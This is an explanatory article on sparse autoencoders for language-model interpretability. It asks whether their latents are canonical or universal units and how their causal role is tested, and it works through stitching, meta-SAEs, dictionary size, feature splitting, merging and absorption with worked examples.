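# Are Sparse Autoencoder Features Universal Units, and How Can Their Causal Role Be Tested?

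## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and the two claims made about it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow. Many entries respond to recognisable things, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers label each entry with whatever it seems to respond to, then use the labelled dictionary as a list of the model's parts.

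People often make two claims about the features an SAE learns. The first is that these features are the model's own units, so any good SAE trained on the model would find them, and perhaps any similar model would have them too. The second is that the model uses them to produce its output. Training an SAE does not guarantee that either claim is true.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately, and both add their results to the list. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers for one token at one point in the model. It has 512 dimensions in the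 small open model Pythia-70m and 3,584 in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The obvious candidates for a model's parts are neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes each neuron's axis special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could transform all its coordinates, undo the change in the weights that read them, and have the same model with different axes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, therefore says there is little reason to expect single residual-stream coordinates to correspond to anything meaningful.

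Neurons turned out to be hard to read as well. In the one-layer language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the activation is

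$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i .$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If only one feature is active, with value $t$, then reading along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly from two dimensions. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one where no features are active. The scheme is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

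Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can also produce polysemantic neurons. For example, a model might have one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each calling for a different next token. Training favours a neuron that fires for two of the contexts, because the average loss is then ln 2, about 0.7, compared with ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if it fires for only one.

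Work from 2026 has considerably weakened the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the token "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They report that most neurons have a single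 dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons in vision models. So an SAE may be less necessary for an MLP layer than it seemed in 2023. These results do less to weaken the case for SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead.

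### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If each activation is a sparse sum of directions drawn from a set larger than the number of dimensions, finding those directions from the activations alone is a problem called dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger methods partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because a stronger method might recover information that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer.

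The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into $m$ latent values, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those values back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ allows no negative values and leaves most values at zero. Each of the $m$ entries is a latent, and $m$ is the dictionary size, or width. Column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$: the vector that the latent, when it fires, adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the training loss in a form that covers the common designs:

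$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises dense use of the dictionary. The third, which only some designs include, revives latents that have stopped firing. None of the terms involves concepts or measures the effect on the language model's output.

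The designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the rest, which also shrinks the values that survive.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and zeroes the others.
- BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest values across a batch of $b$ activations, so some tokens get more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
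- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and passes higher values through unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

A toy SAE with four latents shows the arithmetic on a two-dimensional activation, $x = (2.0, -0.5)$. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with a bias of −0.2 on every latent, and the decoder has no bias.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Before ReLU | Value |
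|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, −1) = (1.8, −0.3). The SAE error term, $x - \hat{x}$, is (0.2, −0.2), with squared length 0.08. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is 0.08 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.92. Removing the encoder bias would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.00, so the penalty makes the loss lower when the latent values are slightly too small. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and no bias would keep latent 1 at its full 2.0 and drop latent 4, leaving an error of (0, −0.5). Over a whole dataset, researchers usually report explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions reproduce, where 1 is perfect.

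### Latents and features

Suppose latent 1 fires mostly on French text. The latent is a row of encoder weights, a decoder direction and a value on each input, and it exists whether or not anyone can interpret it. "French" is a label that a person or another language model attaches after reading the passages on which the latent is most active. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as being written in French. Whether latent 1 captures that feature is an empirical question. Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, calls latents "features", which assumes that latents capture features. Leask and colleagues distinguish the two terms in a glossary.

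The word "feature" is hard to define, even without reference to SAEs. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" counts as one, which seems wrong. If a feature must be a property that humans understand, the definition excludes anything that only a model has discovered. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition also requires features to be shared across networks, but whether they are shared is part of what needs testing.

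### Canonical units and universality

Leask and colleagues state the first claim precisely. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (no features are missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). A dictionary must meet all three conditions to count as the list of the model's basic units.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text; a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. They conjectured that an idealised set of "true features" lay behind these results, and that dictionary learning would recover them if the dictionary had no size limit. A small dictionary would then be a coarse summary of the same features, and the exact number of latents would matter little.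 They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features. Leask and colleagues later tested the conjecture with SAEs of different sizes and argued against it.

Universality is a claim about what different models have in common. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations of five objects. They found that the networks consistently used the same algorithm, which maps each element to a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. Several families of matrices work for a given group, and which families a network learned, and how many, varied with its random starting point. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence against strong universality, the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar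 ways, and for weak universality, the claim that models share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

Applied to dictionaries, the strong form of universality means that separately trained models represent all the same features, and the weak form means that they represent many of the same features. Either form could be true without SAEs finding those features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, hold that language models learn weakly universal features and that SAEs capture them inconsistently. Conversely, a latent could recur in every dictionary and still be a compound of smaller features.

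### Cosine similarity and its chance level

To say that two dictionaries contain "the same" latent, one needs a measure of closeness. For SAEs trained at the same site of one model, the usual choice is the cosine similarity between decoder directions $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Researchers typically take a latent from one dictionary and find its highest cosine with any latent in the other. That maximum is well above zero even for random directions. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The largest of 16,384 such draws is about four standard deviations above the mean, so a latent with no counterpart still has a best match of about 0.2. In the 2,304 dimensions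 of Gemma-2-2B, the same number of draws gives about 0.08. A best match of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance in the smaller model but well above chance in the larger one. Real decoder directions also cluster in some parts of the space, which can raise the true chance level.

The formula has no direct meaning between models, because each model has its own axes and often its own number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues instead ran two models on the same text and correlated their latents' values across tokens.

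### Three statements about one latent

Take an invented latent that researchers have labelled "chess". Three different statements could make it look like a real part of the model:

- It fires when the text is about chess, and seldom otherwise.
- A similar latent appears in other dictionaries or other models.
- The model's output depends on it, so that changing its value changes the predictions.

A latent can fire reliably on one concept without being universal or affecting the model's output. For example, a latent might fire on nearly all chess articles and little else. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, might instead have one latent for opening names and another for endgames, neither pointing in nearly the same direction as the original. The weights of later layers might also be nearly orthogonal to the original direction, so that deleting the latent's contribution leaves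 every next-token probability unchanged.

A latent can also recur across SAEs without matching its label or having a causal effect. For example, ten retrained SAEs might all contain a close copy of the latent, but it fires on any letter followed by a digit, including chess squares, vitamins and spreadsheet cells. It was labeled as a chess feature because whoever wrote the label saw only the strongest examples, which happened to come from chess sites. Deleting the latent has no effect because later layers get the same information from elsewhere. The latent recurs because all ten SAEs were trained on activations in which this pattern is common.

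The output may also depend on a latent that is neither specific to one concept nor found in other dictionaries. For example, deleting a latent could make legal chess moves less likely even though the latent also fires on recipes, tax law and many other subjects. It could also be missing from every other dictionary because each one divides that region of activation space differently.

Bricken and colleagues tested all three separately. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired. A dictionary trained on a second model, identical except for its random seed, contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. An SAE could in principle produce both results by picking up structure in the text that the network doesn't use. They therefore also set the first latent to zero, and the model's predictions of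 Arabic tokens got worse.

Two other latents fire on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, yet their estimated effects on the vocabulary as a whole correlate negatively. Both latents strongly boost only one token, the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their remaining weights look like interference. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the effects by the tokens that actually came next, latents that fired similarly again had similar effects. They drew that conclusion for a one-layer model, where a latent acts on the output almost directly. In a deeper model, later layers can amplify a latent's contribution, cancel it or leave it unused.

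## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes on one model

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary keeps changing the list of latents. If a language model has its own units and a large enough SAE finds them, the list should stop changing at some point. Instead, a latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower latents in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. The base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found are an early example. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, one San Francisco latent in an SAE of about 1 million latents became two in an SAE of 4 million and eleven in an SAE of 34 million. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, describes a weekday latent in an SAE with 768 latents. An SAE with 49,152 latents had separate latents for the individual days,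 and the mean of their directions was close to the direction of the weekday latent.

Splitting fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a small dictionary coarsely summarizes the true features. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger SAEs that were unrelated to any of the nearby latents in the smallest. A larger dictionary can therefore divide up what a smaller one already covers, or cover something the smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish the two cases.

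### How stitching works

Two SAEs trained on the same activations write into the same space, so one can build a hybrid by taking a set $A$ of latents from the small SAE and a set $B$ from the large one:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in B} f_j(x)\, d_j + \alpha\, b_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\, b_{\text{large}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|} .$$

Here $d_i$ is a decoder direction and the $b$ terms are the two decoder biases. The biases hardly matter, because those of different SAEs at one site were almost identical (their cosine was never below 0.997). The procedure then runs as follows:

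1. For each latent in the large SAE, find its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the small SAE.
2. If the highest cosine is below a threshold, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Insert the novel latents into the small SAE one at a time.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every small-SAE latent whose cosine with it exceeds the threshold. For each connected group of latents, remove the members that came from the small SAE and insert those from the large one.
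5. After each change, measure the mean squared reconstruction error and the average number of active latents per token, which the literature calls L0.

Step 4 swaps latents because inserting a reconstruction latent without removing the latents it replaces would add the same information twice, and the hybrid's reconstruction would overshoot. Once every group has been through step 4, the hybrid is the large SAE.

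Leask and colleagues applied this test to eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with 768-dimensional activations. The dictionaries double in size at each step, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. As the dictionaries grow, reconstruction error falls steadily from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stays between 35 and 44. They repeated the test on two SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

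### What the larger dictionary adds

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 have no close match in the smallest SAE at a threshold of 0.7. Bussmann and Leask inserted all 1,536 into the smallest SAE, one at a time, and recorded whether the error fell or rose.

| Latents from the 1,536-latent SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (highest cosine 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 |
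| Reconstruction (highest cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The label "novel" is reliable by this measure because 96% of the latents with that label lowered the smaller SAE's error. Inserting all 657 together cut the error by almost 10%. The label "reconstruction" is much less reliable, since nearly a third of those latents also lowered the error.

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE respond to words such as "suggest" and "note" (cosine similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to protection and privacy (0.30). The best match expected by chance is about 0.12, so these neighbours are related to the latent but are not copies of it. If the small SAE lacks the information this latent carries, it should do especially badly on text where the latent fires.

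| SAE | Error when the latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs have above-average error where "make sure" appears, so the relevant measure is the gap between them, not the rise in the small SAE's error alone. The small SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.478 on ordinary tokens and by 0.774 where "make sure" appears. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents.

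Inserting novel latents raises L0 because the hybrid has more latents that can fire. Swapping the connected groups then lowers it because the larger SAE covers similar information with fewer active latents. Most single swaps raised the error, though the swapping phase as a whole lowered it on average. Leask and colleagues alternated the two phases to move smoothly from 768 latents through 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 to 12,288.

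Two SAEs might also differ, whatever their size, because training is partly random. As a control, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% when they matched the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one. The control covers only these SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, and agreement between training runs may depend on the type of SAE, according to the research group EleutherAI.

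Bussmann and Leask also collected the novel latents from successive sizes into a single dictionary and retrained its decoder. With 40,214 latents, this "Frankenstein" SAE reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison favors the Frankenstein SAE because they did not constrain its L0, and any SAE reconstructs better when more of its latents can be active. A version with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

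Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete, but it can only show that one is not. Each comparison shows that the smaller SAE misses something the larger one has, but the largest SAE may be incomplete too.

### What the threshold decides

Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold based on where inserted latents began to do harm in GPT-2. An idealised calculation suggests why the threshold is near this value. Suppose a large-SAE latent contributes $t\,d$ to an activation, where $d$ has length 1, and the closest small-SAE direction has cosine $c$ with $d$. If the small SAE reconstructs as much of this contribution as that single direction allows, it leaves a squared error of $t^2(1-c^2)$. Inserting the large-SAE latent at full strength adds $t\,d$ but leaves the small SAE's partial reconstruction in place, so the squared error becomes $t^2c^2$. Insertion reduces the error when $c^2 < 1-c^2$,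 or when $c$ is below about 0.707.

The same arithmetic shows that "novel" need not mean a new concept. Suppose a broad latent splits into $n$ perpendicular narrower ones, and the broad direction is their mean. Its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for a two-way split, 0.58 for a three-way split and 0.38 for a seven-way split, such as the days of the week. Stitching would count the two-way split as reconstruction and the seven-way split as novel, although both only divide an existing latent. Real split latents usually point in partly similar directions, which raises these cosines, but the count of 657 probably includes some fine distinctions within concepts that the small SAE already had.

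In Gemma, inserted latents stopped helping at a cosine of about 0.4, so Leask and colleagues used that threshold instead. They may have stopped helping at such a low cosine because several small-SAE latents jointly covered the inserted direction. Four mutually perpendicular latents that each have a cosine of 0.4 with a direction can together reproduce 64% of its squared length. The threshold has to be refitted for each model, so the proportions of novel latents in GPT-2 and Gemma are not comparable.

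Decoder cosine also does not measure when a latent fires. This made little difference in the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, where decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity above a cosine of 0.5. Such agreement is not guaranteed elsewhere. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. The two measures also differ when a latent splits. If a latent divides into four that keep its direction and each take a quarter of its squared activation, every piece has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a latent distribute its weight over several counterparts,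 and in this example each piece receives a quarter.

All eight GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that doubling the dictionary size requires about twice as many distinct activations before reconstruction stops improving. Some differences between the largest GPT-2 dictionaries could therefore come from incomplete training.

### Splitting latents into meta-latents

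While stitching, Leask and colleagues noticed that some latents in the larger SAE were close to more than one latent in the smaller SAE, which feature splitting would not produce. The larger SAE seemed to have combined features. For example, a small dictionary might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a latent for "blue square". A sparsity penalty can favour the merged latent because it lets one latent fire instead of two.

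To look for merged latents, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and gave it 2,304 meta-latents. About four meta-latents are active for each direction, so each meta-latent helps reconstruct about 85 directions on average. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

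The reconstructions explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would cover only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions. Training would raise that 5% somewhat, but the gap is wide enough to show that the latents share a lot of structure. Much of this structure also appears in smaller SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, accuracy fell only slightly.

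They also checked whether the decompositions made sense. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so "scientist" and "Germany" would be enough to pick out Einstein. The descriptions of the meta-latents were also based on the latents they were active on, including the one being tested, which gives GPT-4o-mini some help.

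Meta-SAEs test whether latents are atomic. They show that many latents in a large GPT-2 dictionary share parts, and that people can often name those parts. But 45% of the variance remains unexplained, so the latents may contain more than these parts. Some of the remainder may be noise, and some may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also doesn't establish that the language model builds "Einstein" from these parts.

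How far latents decompose also depends on the design of the SAE, so it cannot be purely a property of the language model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own. At the largest dictionary size, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions and 42% in Matryoshka directions. The BatchTopK latents shared more structure as the dictionary grew, while the amount shared by Matryoshka latents stayed about the same.

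In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) turned the test into a training penalty, which applied whenever a meta-SAE trained alongside the main SAE could easily rebuild one of the main SAE's directions. On GPT-2 Large, the method separated the two senses of "too" ("too hot" and "me too") that some latents had mixed. Co-activation between latents fell by 7.5%, and the average score for how well a written description predicts a latent's activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Only 51.6% of matched latents had a better score than before, so the method makes a dictionary slightly more atomic but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

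### Do the same latents persist in much larger dictionaries?

Leask and colleagues studied two language models, and their SAEs were all much smaller than the largest that companies have trained. Later work covers more models and larger dictionaries, but its findings do not all agree.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical units may exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that every representation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of atoms. If the atoms occur in enough combinations, and sparse combinations of them remain distinguishable, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer active directions per input. A shorter dictionary could do it only by sometimes using at least $2K$. An SAE too small to hold the whole list should then learn the commonest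 atoms. With atoms ordered by frequency $p_i$, an SAE of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$, provided that training sets the sparsity correctly. On this theory small dictionaries are bound to be incomplete, so the missing "make sure" latent counts for nothing against canonical units. The useful question is whether the latents that a small SAE does find are still there in the larger ones.

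Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They matched directions one-to-one between SAEs of different sizes, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. This is strong evidence that enlarging a dictionary does not replace everything in it.

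It conflicts less with the stitching results than it first appears to, because the comparisons run in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues measured what share of the large dictionary has a counterpart in the small one, while Peng and colleagues measured what share of the small dictionary survives in the large one. In Peng and colleagues' first model, about 2,970 features survive, which is 2.3% of the largest dictionary. Their survival is weak evidence about whether the other 97.7% are atoms, compounds or duplicates.

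Two studies disagree about which latents are composite. Leask and colleagues rebuilt large-SAE latents from a few hundred or thousand broad ones and concluded that the large-SAE latents were composite. Peng and colleagues instead described a latent in their 4,096-latent SAE as a mixture of narrower latents from the 131,072-latent SAE. That latent fired on mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Linear algebra permits both descriptions, and each study had to treat one dictionary as the provisional list of parts in order to decompose the other.

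Labelled data gives some independent evidence. Peng and colleagues took three sets of nested categories (spelling prefixes, places and species) and searched each SAE for the latent that best detected each category. Average detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for both broad and narrow categories. In the 512-latent SAE, a broad latent for the letter "a" detected 96% of inputs beginning "ab" and 99% of those beginning "as". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the corresponding latent detected only 24% and 39%, and separate "ab" and "as" latents detected most of the rest. The broad latent recovered at still larger sizes.

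The dip vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from sparsity settings that are too strict. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a toy experiment on a task with a known, limited set of features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features an SAE appeared to find levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. So a comparison between sizes can mislead if the sparsity setting is wrong for either SAE.

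According to the theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so split latents are not evidence that a network lacks the broader category. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that when one feature always accompanies another, as "music" accompanies "jazz", the latents' directions are not unique, though their firing patterns still can be. Part of the music direction can move between the two latents without changing when either fires.

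There is good evidence that ordinary SAEs are incomplete and often non-atomic. This does not rule out a canonical set, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists. The case for atoms rests on embedding models, and nobody has shown the same persistence in the token-by-token activations where researchers usually apply SAEs.

### Choosing a dictionary size

There is no correct dictionary size, so the choice depends on the task, and partly on how rare the concepts of interest are. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 words in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals, against their three SAEs. A dictionary became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency in the text reached roughly one over the number of live latents (those that ever fire). A concept that appears once in ten million tokens therefore calls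 for roughly ten million live latents.

A dictionary's nominal size can be a poor guide to how many of its latents are live. About 2% of latents in the 1-million SAE were dead, against 65% in the 34-million SAE, which left the larger SAE with around 12 million live latents. It had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

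Larger dictionaries also take more compute to train, and each increase in size helps less. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, doubling the dictionary size with 1.28 billion training tokens raised explained variance by 2 to 3 percentage points. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write that a dictionary with too few latents omits concepts or packs several into one latent, while one with too many has dead or duplicate latents. They advise giving more weight to the latents that contribute most to each activation, because in the SAEs they tested these were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, which a plain average over the dictionary would hide.

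Better reconstruction often doesn't improve performance on a particular task. When Leask and colleagues tried to predict properties such as a review's sentiment from a single latent, the best dictionary size varied by dataset. They also tested whether deleting the latents for one concept left other concepts unaffected, and larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though unevenly. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite, reports a similar decline on Gemma Scope SAEs between 16,000 and 1 million latents.

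Results differ for unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They divided the resulting increase in loss on that author by the increase on the authors the model should remember. A ratio of 1 means that the suppression harmed both equally.

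| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped greatly in the two biggest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues attribute the gains to cleaner separation between latents for the two groups of authors, and in GPT-2 Large the overlap between those latents fell as the dictionary grew. Better reconstruction may also explain some of the improvement. They compared the edited model with the original one, so both loss increases include the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. If a larger SAE reconstructs better, that shared error shrinks and the ratio rises even if the latents are no more selective.

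Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. The final score should then come from data that wasn't used to choose the size. Repeating the analysis at a very different size is also worthwhile. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports nearly identical results at 16,000 and 262,000 latents for an experiment on languages and scripts in Gemma-3-27B. In *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE latents to guide how training data is made, performance stayed stable from 16,384 to 131,072 latents. A result that holds at only one size may still be useful, but it describes that particular SAE and gives little reason to think the model has the same units.

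## Why training for sparsity splits, merges and absorbs features

A dictionary that doesn't match the features the model represents can have a lower SAE training loss than one that does. In a few simple cases, the difference in loss can be calculated exactly.

### Merging independent features

In the "blue square" example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each of the six has its own direction, and these directions are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for a blue square is then $u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}}$. One dictionary might have a latent for each colour and each shape. Another might have a latent for each combination. Its blue-square latent would have the direction $(u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ and fire with value $\sqrt{2}$.

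| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a blue square | L1 cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour or shape | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square exactly, but an L1 penalty favours the merged one. TopK with $k = 1$ also favours it, because the six-latent dictionary then has to drop either the colour or the shape, which leaves a squared error of 1. With $k = 2$ they tie.

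Merging uses up latents quickly. Representing four attributes with ten possible values each takes 40 latents if the values are separate but 10,000 if they are combined, while the L1 penalty for an input falls only from 4 to 2. A small dictionary has too few latents for this, which is consistent with the composite latents that researchers found in a large one using meta-SAEs. Merging also works badly when the features often occur apart. If blue appears with no shape, the nine-latent dictionary reconstructs it best by weakly activating all three of its blue latents, which still leaves a squared error of 0.25.

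### Absorption

When one feature implies another, an SAE can lower its loss without any extra latents. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. An accurate dictionary has one latent for each direction. In an absorbing dictionary, the "short" latent has direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$, and the "starts with S" latent does not activate on that word.

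| Token | Activation | Accurate latent values (S, short) | L1 cost | Absorbing latent values (S, short) | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | $s$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | $s + w$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

An ordinary encoder can produce these values exactly. The first latent's encoder direction, $s - w$, gives 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short". The second's, $\sqrt{2}\,w$, gives 0 on "snake" and 1.41 on "short".

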